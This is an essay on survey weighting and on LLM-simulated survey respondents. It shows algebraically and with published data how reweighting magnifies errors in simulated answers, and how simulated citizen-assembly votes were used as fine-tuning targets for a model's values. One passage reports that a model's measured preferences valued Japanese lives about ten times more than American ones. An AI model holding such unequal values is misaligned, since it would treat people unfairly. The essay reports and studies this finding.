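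This assumption often fails in practice, especially in opt-in polls, whose respondents sign up online instead of being selected at random. In the lecture *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, cites a 2018 study in which the best combination of adjustments removed only about 30 percent of the original bias.

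### What unequal weights cost

Weighting also makes a result noisier, because it depends more on fewer people. The usual measure of this is the design effect of the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = *n* × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²,

where *n* is the number of respondents. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision.

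In the railway poll, the post-stratification weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 1,456, so the design effect is 1.46 and the effective sample size is 687. The 100 people with a weight of 3 account for 900 of the 1,456. The margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 points. Raking produces less extreme weights, with a design effect of 1.30.

The formula is an approximation that does not take people's answers into account. It overstates the margin of error in this example because much of the disagreement is between cells, and post-stratification removes the error caused by random variation in how many people from each cell end up in the sample. A cell-by-cell calculation gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points.

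Pollsters can limit the noise by trimming, which means capping the largest weights. The underrepresented groups then remain somewhat underrepresented, so trimming reduces random error but introduces bias.

### One man in Illinois

During the 2016 presidential campaign, the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* repeatedly polled a panel of around 3,000 people. Their poll generally showed Donald Trump ahead when nearly every other poll showed Hillary Clinton ahead. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* traced part of the difference to one panelist, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump. According to Cohn's figures, quoted in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016), the man's weight was as much as 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest. His answers could improve Trump's margin by a point and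 were enough to put Trump's support among black voters in double digits.

In a sample of 3,000, a man with 30 times the average weight accounts for 1 percent of the total weight. If everyone else had equal weights, his weight would also reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 2,340.

His weight was so large because the pollsters matched the sample to the population for small groups, such as young minority voters, and had very few respondents in his. An ordinary poll might have included him once, but these pollsters contacted the same people repeatedly, so the bad luck of having selected him affected every round, as Cohn explains in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Yikes* (2016).

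Cohn's headline overstated the man's effect by saying he was "distorting national polling averages". StatsChat's *Weighting surveys* (2016) calls the story exaggerated but a great illustration of weighting. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) points out that the panel also included a heavily weighted young black man who supported Clinton. The pollsters' decision to also weight the panel by how people said they had voted in 2012 mattered more. Removing that weight generally moved the result by 1 to 2 points, and in 3 of 14 weeks it turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead.

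Arie Kapteyn, who directed the university centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to trim the weights. He said that the heavily weighted people contributed to an unbiased, though possibly noisier, estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed. In *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016), he argued that the weighted estimate isn't unbiased and that a better method was available, multilevel regression and post-stratification ("Mister P"). This method estimates opinion in each cell with a statistical model that also draws on similar cells, then weights the cells by their population shares, so a single respondent has much less influence. But Gelman concedes that it can't correct a sample with more Trump supporters than its demographics would predict.

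The man in Illinois answered honestly, but his answer was unusual for his group. Weighting by past vote had a different weakness. Weights rely on people truthfully reporting which group they belong to, and some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. If some of the panel's supposed Obama voters had not voted for him, matching the 2012 result left the poll with too few actual Obama voters.

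### A quarter of Hispanics with submarine licences

In opt-in polls, many people don't answer truthfully. These polls pay small rewards, which attract what Pew calls bogus respondents, who answer anything to finish quickly. In 2022 Pew asked 569 opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine, which almost no one is. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 12 percent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24 percent of those who said they were Hispanic and 2 percent of everyone else.

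The subgroups in that test were small, but a larger study found the same pattern. In 2021 Pew surveyed three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited ones, each with about 5,000 people, and weighted each on 12 variables. The table, from Kennedy's lecture, shows the percentage of respondents who said they had served in the military.

| Group | Benchmark | Random samples | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
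| All adults | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Aged 18–34 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Aged 55 and over | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| White | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Black | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Hispanic | 4 | 9 | 29 |

The opt-in samples were as accurate as the random ones for people aged 55 and over, but they were off by 23 points for young adults and 25 points for Hispanic adults. However, they came slightly closer than the random samples to the true share of people who have a retirement savings account.

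The best-known error of this kind appeared in December 2023, when one in five young Americans in a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the result as almost certainly wrong. When Pew put the same statement to its randomly recruited panel a month later, 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed. Measured opposition to legal abortion among young adults also fell, from 48 to 23 percent.

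Kennedy distinguishes two possible causes of such errors. Opt-in panel members who say they are young may really be young but unusual for their age, which a better statistical model can correct. Or they may not be young, which no model can correct because weighting relies on their stated age. Suppose half of the people who say they are Hispanic in a poll are not. Raising the group's weight to its population share also raises the weight of the impostors, who still account for half of the group's weighted answers.

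It is less clear how much weighting magnified the errors in Pew's data. When respondents falsely claim to belong to a group, they make it larger in the sample, so it may need less upweighting. The errors remained after weighting on 12 variables, and weighting would magnify them in any sample where the group was still underrepresented.

Removing bogus respondents doesn't always improve the result either. Mercer surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents just after the 2024 election and used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station, to flag 18 percent of them as bogus. Removing them improved most measures of data quality but made the estimate of the vote worse. The full weighted sample showed Trump and Kamala Harris tied, when Trump had won by 2 points. Without the flagged respondents, Harris led by 3. The genuine respondents leaned toward Harris, while the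 bogus ones tended to say they had voted for Trump, possibly just because he won, so the two errors had been offsetting each other.

### Adjustment error

Survey methodologists use the term adjustment error for cases where a correction after data collection makes the data less accurate or adds new errors, according to a guide from ACRL, an American association of academic librarians. The term comes from total survey error, a framework that sorts a survey's mistakes by their source. *TED-On* (2019) explains that the framework separates measurement errors, which concern the answers, from representation errors, which concern who is in the sample. Adjustment error is a representation error, as are errors from people missing from the list the sample is drawn from, chance in sampling, and people who don't respond.

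Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted this framework to simulated surveys and called the result TS2E. According to Suchecki and Florès, TS2E attributes errors to the stages of designing a simulation, and Sen and colleagues applied it to data from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Attributing errors to stages is useful because a researcher who sees only the final error can't tell whether to change the personas, the prompt or the weights.

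In a simulated survey, adjustment error would include tripling the weight of a group whose answers the model gets wrong. This can make the estimate worse even though the demographic mix improves, because the wrong answers now count for more. It therefore helps to separate composition error, which comes from wrong weights, from response error, which comes from wrong answers within groups.

### When respondents are free

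The pollsters in 2016 gave one man a huge weight because they couldn't find more people like him. A language model can simulate a thousand 19-year-old black men in Illinois within minutes. A researcher can put the right number of personas in every cell, so all the weights equal 1 and the design effect disappears. Simulation also avoids refusals and respondents who lie about their age to earn a reward.

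Weighting a simulated poll still requires a within-cell assumption, but instead of assuming that the respondents in a cell resemble the people who didn't respond, it assumes that the model's answers for a cell resemble those of the real people in it. The simulated members of a group are in one way closer to Pew's bogus respondents than to the man in Illinois, because no member of the group is answering. Unlike the bogus respondents, though, a model uses information about the group, and its answers are sometimes quite good.

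As in the two-group country, simulating more people reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose a model's estimate of support for a policy is 5 points too high on average, and about half of its simulated people support the policy. With 500 simulated people, the random error is about 2.2 points, so the typical total error is √(5² + 2.2²) = 5.5 points. With 5,000 or a million, it is 5.0. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

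Using several models can help only if they make different mistakes. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* cites work by Zerhoudi on six models, whose agreement could hide shared errors. The best models improved substantially when the researchers gave them real people's answers from the same survey.

Researchers therefore still need real members of small groups to check whether the model's answers for those groups are right, even though the model can now fill the cells without them. These people are as hard to find as they were in 2016.

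### One million Korean personas

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined how well a set of personas matches a real population before any model answers a question. They sorted a million invented South Koreans from a public NVIDIA dataset into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared the cells' shares with official statistics.

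The total variation distance from the official register of residents for April 2026 was 0.0181, so the share of any group formed by combining these cells is off by at most 1.81 percentage points. A random survey of about 2,900 people has a margin of error of the same size. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 percentage points, equivalent to the margin of error of a survey of about 30,000 people.

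Raking to the April 2026 totals for sex, age and province cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Post-stratification cut it to zero, as it always does when every cell contains someone. The smallest cell here had 246 personas. The weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, with a design effect of 1.002. These weights were mild, well within the 0.7 to 1.5 range that Korean rules allow for election polls and far below the weight of 30 in the American poll.

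Finer groups are harder to match. When Song and Hong used single years of age, the distance from the April register rose to 4.21 points before any adjustment. Simple post-stratification was also ruled out because 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty.

They call a demographic match necessary but not sufficient for valid answers. The 1.81-point limit applies to group shares. It also limits the error in a simulated opinion only if personas and real people in the same cell give the same average answer. They didn't test this condition. Matching demographics may achieve little even with real respondents. In a Korean simulation of election polls that they cite, weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias, because these characteristics explain only part of how people vote.

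The composition error in this dataset is also small compared with typical response errors. The U.S. and German persona panels that Doudkin tested missed real percentages by about 12 points on average. If Korean simulations are anywhere near as inaccurate, perfecting the demographic mix would remove only a small part of the total error. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) addresses response error by comparing a synthetic panel's answers with those of a national Korean survey.

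### Choosing the population to match

Both distances, 1.81 and 0.56 points, are for the same million personas, and much of the difference between them comes from Korea's rapid ageing. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17 percent of the personas, compared with 15.20 percent of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.30 percent in April 2026. Weighting by age group to the April 2026 figures would give the answers of people aged 70 and over 7 percent more weight, while weighting to the January 2025 figures would leave that weight almost unchanged. Over those 15 months, the official population changed by more than twice the distance between the personas and the January 2025 register.

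Using the latest statistics solves that problem, but researchers must still decide whom to count. The Korean register includes citizens who live abroad and excludes foreign residents. The census leaves out people living abroad, and its total population includes 1.9 million foreign adults. For 2024, Song and Hong found a distance of 0.56 points when they compared the personas with Korean nationals only, and 1.42 points when they used the total population.

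The register is the natural choice for an election poll, because the electorate is drawn from it. For a question about rents or public transport, it makes more sense to include everyone who lives in the country. But weighting by sex, age and province can't add foreigners' opinions. It can only give more weight to provinces and age groups with many foreigners, and unless some of the personas are foreign residents, the extra weight goes to simulated Koreans.

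## When upweighting a group magnifies simulation error

Weights change how much each group counts toward a total, but they don't change the simulated answers. Simple algebra shows when reweighting makes the total more accurate and when it makes it less accurate.

For each group, let π be its population share, *w* its weight, μ the real fraction of its members who support some policy, and *b* the signed error of the simulation, so that simulated support is μ + *b*. Adding up *w*(μ + *b*) over all the groups gives the simulated total, and adding up πμ gives the true one. The difference between them is

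error of the total = Σ(*w* − π)μ + Σ*wb*,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The part with *w* − π is the composition error, and Σ*wb* is the response error.

Post-stratification makes every *w* equal to π, which removes the composition error. The response error becomes Σπ*b*, which may be smaller or larger than before.

Error from a sample's demographic composition can easily be smaller than error in the simulated answers. For Song and Hong's Korean personas, the composition error was at most 1.81 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, counting only sex, age and province. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) drew 640 personas from the same collection, and the answers that OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave for them differed from national surveys by an average of 31 points.

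Sometimes researchers give a group more than its population share on purpose, for example so that a majority doesn't always outvote it. The population's overall opinion is then the wrong benchmark. The right one is the total that real answers would give with the same weights, and measured against that, only the response error is left. For two groups A and B, with a weight of *w* on B, it is

response error = *wb*_B + (1 − *w*)*b*_A = *b*_A + *w*(*b*_B − *b*_A).

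Raising B's weight by 10 percentage points changes the error by a tenth of *b*_B − *b*_A. If this difference has the same sign as the existing error, the error grows. If it has the opposite sign, the error shrinks and, with enough extra weight, crosses zero and grows in the other direction.

The rule is similar for more than two groups. If a researcher raises one group's weight and lowers all the others in proportion, the total's error grows in the same direction when that group's error has the same sign and is larger.

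### A majority that flips

Suppose group A is 80 percent of the population and group B is 20 percent, and a policy is supported by 40 percent of A and 60 percent of B. True support is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 percent. A model simulates A correctly but exaggerates the difference between the groups, estimating B's support at 80 percent. A second model in the table understates the difference and estimates B's support at 50 percent.

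| Weight of B | Real answers | Simulated, B at 80% | Response error | Simulated, B at 50% | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 44% | +2 | 41% | −1 |
| 20% | 44% | 48% | +4 | 42% | −2 |
| 40% | 48% | 56% | +8 | 44% | −4 |

When B has a weight of 10 percent, half its population share, the exaggerating model gives a total of 44 percent. This is correct only because two errors cancel. Too little weight on B lowers the total by 2 points, and B's exaggerated answers raise it by 2. Correcting the weight to 20 percent removes the composition error but doubles the response error, so the total becomes 4 points too high.

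With B weighted at 40 percent, the simulation reports 56 percent support, whereas real answers with the same weights would give 48 percent, so the simulation now wrongly shows a majority in favor of the policy. Simulated support passes 50 percent once B's weight exceeds 25 percent, but real support would pass it only if B's weight exceeded 50 percent.

Doubling B's weight also doubles the muting model's error, but in the other direction. When B's weight is 40 percent, the model's total is 44 percent, which happens to match the population's true opinion. B's real answers would give a total of 48 percent at that weight, so the model's total is 4 points too low.

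Doubling B's weight from 20 to 40 percent should move the total by 4 points, but it moves the total by 8 points with the exaggerating model and by 2 with the muting one. In general, moving weight from one group to another changes the simulated total by *r* times as much as it should, where *r* is the simulated difference between the groups divided by the real one. If a model gives both groups the same answers, changing the weights doesn't change the total, and if it reverses the difference, the total moves in the wrong direction.

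### A right total that hides an error

Reweighting can also make a total less accurate even when the response error hasn't changed. Hou and Wang (2026) give an example in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of the field's statistical methods. Two groups each make up half of a population, with real support of 30 and 70 percent, so the true total is 50 percent. A simulation puts both groups 10 points too high and gives the first group 70 percent of the weight. Its total is 52 percent, only 2 points too high. Correcting the weights raises the total to 60 percent, which is 10 points too high.

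The response error was 10 points both before and after reweighting, because both groups have the same error and the weights can't affect it. Reweighting only removed a composition error of −8 points that had offset most of it. A researcher who saw the total error grow might blame the new weights and go back to the old ones, which would hide the response error again.

In the example with groups A and B, correcting B's weight from 10 to 20 percent removes a composition error but enlarges the response error. The size of each change depends partly on how the total error is split. Hou and Wang mainly use a different split, in which the composition error is Σ(*w* − π)(μ + *b*) and the response error is Σπ*b*. With B at 10 percent, this gives a composition error of −4 points and a response error of +4, instead of −2 and +2. The total is the same, but the response error is now 4 points whatever the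 weights are, so correcting the weights no longer seems to magnify it. Hou and Wang advise researchers to say which split they use.

When the benchmark is real answers with the same weights, the simulation is off by 2, 4 and 8 points no matter how one splits the rest.

### From the formula to a claim about real surveys

The algebra is certain, but it doesn't show that upweighting makes simulated surveys worse in practice. That claim needs four premises:

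1. The simulation's errors differ from group to group.
2. The groups that researchers upweight are the ones it simulates worse.
3. The errors are systematic, so they don't average out.
4. Nothing offsets them.

There is a reasonable objection to each.

### How much the errors differ

Reweighting doesn't change an error that all groups share. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) provides the best evidence that simulation errors are partly shared in this way. Six models answered 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, including Kenya, Japan and Pakistan. The models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and 65 percent of that shared part was the same in every country. So about 38 percent of the error variance came from mistakes that reweighting the countries could not change. Doudkin's thirty American groups also had much of their error in common.

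Errors still differed considerably between countries. The simulated difference between two countries was off by 16.6 points on average, compared with 19.9 points for a single country's figure. The error in a difference is *b*_B − *b*_A, so the 16.6 points also indicates how much the error in a total depends on its weights. Moving 10 points of weight from one country to another would typically change the response error by about 1.7 points, up or down. Some of the 16.6 points is sampling noise, and countries probably differ more than groups within a country do.

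### Whether the upweighted groups are worse

The Korean study gives some support to the premise about upweighted groups. Jang and colleagues balanced their 640 personas by sex, age, education and region. GPT-6-sol answered as each persona, choosing between two positions on eight policy questions from two national surveys, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. Across demographic groups, the simulated shares differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average, and by at least 21 points on average in every group. For example, nearly every persona preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent of real respondents.

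The results weren't limited to one model or setup. Five other models were 23 to 31 points off. GPT-6-sol was 41 points off with no persona, 30 points off with four demographic facts, and 31 points off when a full life story was added to those facts.

Among the education groups, the gap on the environmental questions was largest for people with no more than a middle-school education, at 32 points, compared with 23 for people with graduate degrees. These gaps ignore direction, which the formula needs, so they don't establish whether upweighting the least educated would make the total less accurate. The table gives the signed errors in points, calculated from the group shares Jang and colleagues published. The last two columns apply the formula to these errors, first with equal weights, as in the persona pool, and then with half the weight on the least educated and the rest split equally among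 the other groups.

| Position | Middle school or less | High school | College | Graduate | Total, equal weights | Total, least educated at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | −1 | +11 | +26 | +30 | +16.5 | +10.7 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | −15 | −13 | −10 | −9 | −11.8 | −12.8 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | +50 | +30 | +25 | +26 | +32.8 | +38.5 |
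| Renewables before recycling technology | −61 | −42 | −37 | −26 | −41.5 | −48.0 |

Doubling the weight of the worst-simulated group would increase the error on three questions, although the change on penalties is too small to distinguish from noise. It would reduce the error on whether to put the environment before growth, because GPT-6-sol simulated the least educated almost perfectly on that question but overestimated graduates' support by 30 points. The average size of the error would rise from 25.6 to 27.5 points, a modest increase compared with the error under the original weights.

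*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found few clear differences in accuracy between demographic groups in Chile. The study built personas from 1,482 people in a national face-to-face survey and compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with theirs on 16 questions. Accuracy did not clearly differ between men and women or between urban and rural areas. The only clear difference was that the model matched people aged 45 to 59 slightly better than it matched people under 30. The researchers point out that they didn't test education or socioeconomic level, where one would most expect a difference.

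Their measure also provides little information about *b*. Three models matched 94 percent of individuals on trust in political parties, but all their published scores on that question match what a model would get by giving every persona the majority answer. Such a model would capture no differences between groups, so the weights would not affect its total.

The problem is clearest when a group is missing from the source of the personas. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compares ways to estimate Koreans' use of media services. Its persona set included nobody under 19, so the cell for teenagers contained only 19-year-olds, while the real survey's cell covered ages 10 to 19. The simulated answers came much closer to those of real 19-year-olds than to those of teenagers in general. Giving the cell more weight would only have counted the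 19-year-olds more heavily, and as Kim notes, no reweighting of the available personas could have repaired it.

### Whether the errors average out

"Systematic" can mean that an error recurs when a researcher repeats the same question, or that a group's errors go in the same direction on many questions. Only the first is needed for upweighting to magnify the error on a single question.

*Machine Bias* counts against the stronger meaning because it found that the direction of the models' bias changed unpredictably between topics. If that is generally true, upweighting a group will increase the error on some questions and reduce it on others, as in the Korean table, and the average over many questions may hardly change. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who needs only an average over many topics, but anyone who relies on the answer to one question is still exposed to the full error on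 that question.

Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's error, and it can mislead. In a case Hou and Wang calculated, real support is 45 percent and a model produces 50 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval contains the true figure 81.4 percent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 10.9 percent of the time with 1,000. A researcher who upweights a group by simulating more of its members therefore gives the model's error for that group more influence while making the group's estimate look more certain.

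Averaging the six models in the 12-country data wouldn't solve this either, since they shared 58 percent of the error variance.

A researcher can measure a systematic error and subtract it. Zerhoudi tried this by calculating the average error on each answer option in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement came from information specific to each question.

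However, subtracting the same number from every country doesn't change *b*_B − *b*_A, so the corrected total, though closer to the truth, is just as sensitive to the weights as before. Reducing that sensitivity requires real answers that show how the errors differ between groups. Population statistics and simulated answers can't replace them, however detailed. As Hou and Wang explain, two populations could have the same demographics, and so get the same simulated answers, while holding different opinions.

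Disagreement between models is a partial warning sign. Zerhoudi compared pairs of countries whose simulated difference was clearly off by more than 10 points with pairs whose difference was clearly within that limit. The models disagreed more about the pair with the larger error 87 percent of the time. For single countries, the figure was 71 percent. But disagreement is mostly useful for deciding what to check first. Setting aside the fifth of the comparisons with the most disagreement reduced the share of clear cases that were off by more than 10 points from 63.7 percent to 54.8 percent.

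A researcher who has some real respondents can do better by blending their answers with the simulation than by only choosing weights for the simulated groups. Suppose 100 real members of a group have answered, and a large simulation of the same group is off by 10 points. If the researcher weights the two estimates by random error alone, the simulation gets 96 percent of the weight because it includes so many simulated people. Hou and Wang calculate that the most accurate blend gives it about 20 percent, but to find that blend, the researcher has to know roughly how large the bias is.

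Kim also found a promising way to combine simulated answers with real ones, which was to fit a statistical model to the real answers of 50 to 800 people and include the simulated rate for each group as an input. For groups with no real respondents, this improved the estimates at every sample size when one language model supplied the simulated rates, and at the smallest sample sizes when another did. The method uses the real answers to set how strongly it relies on the simulated differences between groups, so it can partly correct a language model that exaggerates or mutes them. Kim devised it after seeing the other results, so it needs a fresh test.

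### Whether anything offsets them

Errors with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a simulation is 4 points too high for group A and 12 points too low for group B. With B at 10 percent of the weight, the total is 2.4 points too high. Raising B to 25 percent makes the total exactly right, and raising it to 40 percent makes the total 2.4 points too low. Upweighting the worse-simulated group can therefore improve a total, but only up to a weight that a researcher can't calculate without knowing both errors.

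Whether errors cancel also depends on the weights. In another example from Hou and Wang, two equally large groups have real support of 30 and 70 percent, and a model puts both at 50. The total is right because the errors of +20 and −20 cancel. If a researcher then gives the second group 70 percent of the weight, real support rises to 58 percent, but the simulated total stays at 50. A simulation that matches a national survey at population weights may therefore be wrong at other weights.

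Corrections aimed at the population as a whole can make this worse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a case in which researchers used real answers to make such a correction to simulated ones. It increased the bias for women by 58.5 percent and reduced it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7 percent. Upweighting women after this correction would have given more weight to answers that were more biased than before.

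I'd treat the premise that nothing offsets the errors as false in general. But a researcher who relies on an offset usually doesn't know it is there, and is likely to lose it by changing the weights.

### What the reweighting tests measured

The published tests of reweighting do not measure magnification directly. A direct test would raise a group's weight in a simulated total and compare the result with real answers weighted the same way.

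Jang and colleagues reweighted personas within each demographic group. Because they had balanced the persona pool, the simulated men, for example, had a different mix of ages, education and regions from the men in the environmental survey. Matching the survey's mix reduced the average gap only from 25.0 to 24.2 points across 60 combinations of group and question. Of 92 differences between groups, the simulation reversed 49 after weighting, up from 45, and got the direction right for 42, up from 41. Ties fell from six to one, which could account for most of the extra reversals, so the increase isn't good evidence that weighting did harm.

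This test shows that the wrong mix of people within groups explains very little of the error. It didn't change any group's weight in a total, so it doesn't show what happens to the total when one group gets more weight.

The reversed differences still matter for weighting, because moving weight between two groups whose difference is reversed moves the simulated total in the wrong direction. Over all eight questions, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. Many of the real differences were small, but among the 39 larger than 5 points, it reversed 19 and got 14 right. For example, real support for stronger penalties for polluters was 53 percent among people aged 60 and over and 49 percent among those aged 19 to 29, while the simulated figures were 32 and 39 percent. Moving weight from the younger group to the older one would slightly raise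 total real support but lower total simulated support.

The nearest thing to a test on a pooled sample comes from Andrew Gordon and colleagues, as Kim reports. They applied multilevel regression and post-stratification to simulated respondents in the same way as to their human sample, and the remaining error in the distribution of answers did not change. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes what appears to be the same study, which surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics. Simulating them individually from demographic personas produced three times as much error as asking the model for the overall distribution. Gordon works for Prolific, which supplies human participants for research, so the company benefits from a conclusion that favors human respondents. The unchanged error fits the formula, because weighting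 can't remove response error, but the study didn't find that weighting increased it.

Suchecki and Florès left their main analysis unweighted, partly because using human survey weights would mean assuming that models have the same gaps as human samples. As a check, they gave each simulated answer the post-stratification weight of the real person it was based on. The share of variance that the personas explained fell only slightly, from 0.192 to 0.179 for people, from 0.695 to 0.692 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.731 to 0.730 for GPT-5-mini. So their finding that personas determine simulated answers too strongly doesn't depend on the weights. But this check measures how predictable the answers are, and a simulated total could become much more or less accurate while the answers stayed equally predictable.

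Some evidence suggests that composition matters more than these tests imply. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compared sets of 30 personas with the real members of the groups they represented in the General Social Survey. Groups whose personas matched them less well on other characteristics also tended to have less accurate simulated answers, with a correlation of 0.63. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few groups with poorly matched personas and inaccurate answers may account for much of the pattern. Some groups may also be hard both to find good personas for and to simulate, in which case better composition wouldn't improve their answers.

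Researchers have therefore measured errors by group more thoroughly than they have measured magnification itself. These errors differ between groups, often by a lot. As long as the model answers for each persona separately, changing the weights doesn't change the answers, so the error in a weighted total can be calculated from the group errors without another experiment. The larger errors in the Korean table were calculated this way from errors measured in one country.

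It is still unknown how often upweighting does harm in practice, because that depends on which groups researchers upweight and on which questions. The tests above don't answer this, but existing survey data would be enough to answer it. A researcher could choose the groups and weights in advance, apply them to simulated and real answers to several hundred questions, and count how often the gap between the two totals grew. The gap would grow on three of the four Korean environmental questions, on one of them by only a point.

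## How weighted simulated answers become a model's target values

An error in a poll misleads its readers. If developers train a model to reproduce the poll's result, the error also affects the model's choices on questions that weren't in the poll. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives a complete example of such training, from census records to a retrained model.

The researchers first had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They summarized each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number and predicts that the model will tend to choose the outcome with the higher number. These functions fit the choices of larger models more closely. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American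 ones. The researchers wanted to replace such values with those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who study and discuss an issue before making recommendations.

### From census records to a retrained model

They simulated the assembly and trained a model on its votes in five steps:

1. They drew personas from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then made each persona a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal chances.
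2. For each pair of outcomes, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct voted as six of these citizens.
3. The share of the six votes became the target. If four citizens preferred the first outcome, the target was 67 percent.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose the first outcome with that probability.
5. They tested it on pairs that they had left out of the training, counting how often it chose the option that most of the simulated citizens preferred.

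The training uses the same logarithmic score as text prediction, so it rewards the model for matching the vote share. A second term keeps the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before this training, to preserve its general abilities.

The data comprised 373 outcomes and 12,746 pairs, of which 2,550 were for testing. After retraining, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also report that its political bias visibly decreased. In open-ended questions, the retrained model chose its highest-utility option 30 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent, so its utilities predict only some of its free-form decisions.

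The party assignment is a weighting decision. It gives the two parties equal weight, leaves out independents, and makes party unrelated to race, state or income, although party is associated with all three in the real electorate. The combined profiles can therefore misrepresent the electorate even if the census data is representative.

In the prompt, the researchers also told simulated Democrats "do not assume far left ideologies" and simulated Republicans "do not assume moderate ideologies", presumably to counter the model's own lean to the left. These instructions move Democrats toward the center and Republicans away from it, but the researchers report no survey data showing how far either group should move.

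The simulated citizens never deliberate, which is the main thing a real assembly does, but adding a discussion might not help much. When Jang and colleagues had simulated Koreans debate in groups of six, between 35 and 50 percent changed sides over three rounds. But in five of six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same even when participants couldn't see each other's responses.

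### What 90.6 percent agreement measures

The simulated votes are both the training target and the answers counted as correct on the test. If Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reversed the opinions of every older citizen, the smaller model would learn the reversed opinions and be marked correct for giving them. The score shows that the training worked, but doesn't measure whether the assembly represents anyone.

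To see how little the score implies about real people, let *a* be the model's agreement with the simulated majority and *s* the fraction of questions on which the simulated majority matches the real one. If the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated, then

agreement with real citizens = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

The training raises agreement with real citizens from 69 to 82 percent if *s* is 90 percent, but lowers it from 45 to 42 percent if *s* is 40 percent. The published score would be 90.6 percent in both cases.

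The true value of *s* may well be high, because many of the pairs are uncontroversial. For example, one of the outcomes is an asteroid devastating the Earth. The simulated citizens must have agreed with each other on most pairs. With only six votes per pair, a model that predicted the assembly's leanings perfectly could reach 90.6 percent only if the average majority was about 76 percent or more, assuming that ties go either way at random. The weights matter most on close questions, which probably contribute little to the score.

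On policy questions, *s* can be much lower. The answers of GPT-6-sol's Korean personas matched the real majority on five of the eight questions that Jang and colleagues asked. If *s* were five in eight, the same training would raise agreement with real citizens only from 56 to 60 percent.

The claim about political bias has a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues judged bias by plotting models' preferences on 150 policies alongside those of American politicians, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the politicians too. The plot shows that the retrained model moved relative to these simulated politicians. That could reflect a real reduction in bias, but comparing the model's preferences with those of actual voters would be much better evidence.

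### From a vote share to a preference

Mazeika and colleagues calculate utilities with a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist who introduced it. Each outcome has an average utility μ, but its utility varies randomly around that average from one choice to the next, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 1, the difference between the average utilities is Φ⁻¹(*P*). A probability of 50 percent then gives a difference of 0, and 84 percent gives a difference of about 1.

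In the example where doubling group B's weight produced 56 percent support instead of 48, the utility difference should be −0.05 but comes out at +0.15. The retrained model therefore has the opposite preference, three times as strong.

The Korean data show how large such errors can be. The table lists the utility differences, calculated the same way, that a model would have if it learned to reproduce each published share exactly.

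| Position | Real share | Utility difference | Simulated share | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68% | +0.47 | 90% | +1.28 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | +0.10 | 43% | −0.18 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51% | +0.03 | 12% | −1.17 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56% | +0.15 | 11% | −1.23 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing | 53% | +0.08 | 98% | +2.05 |

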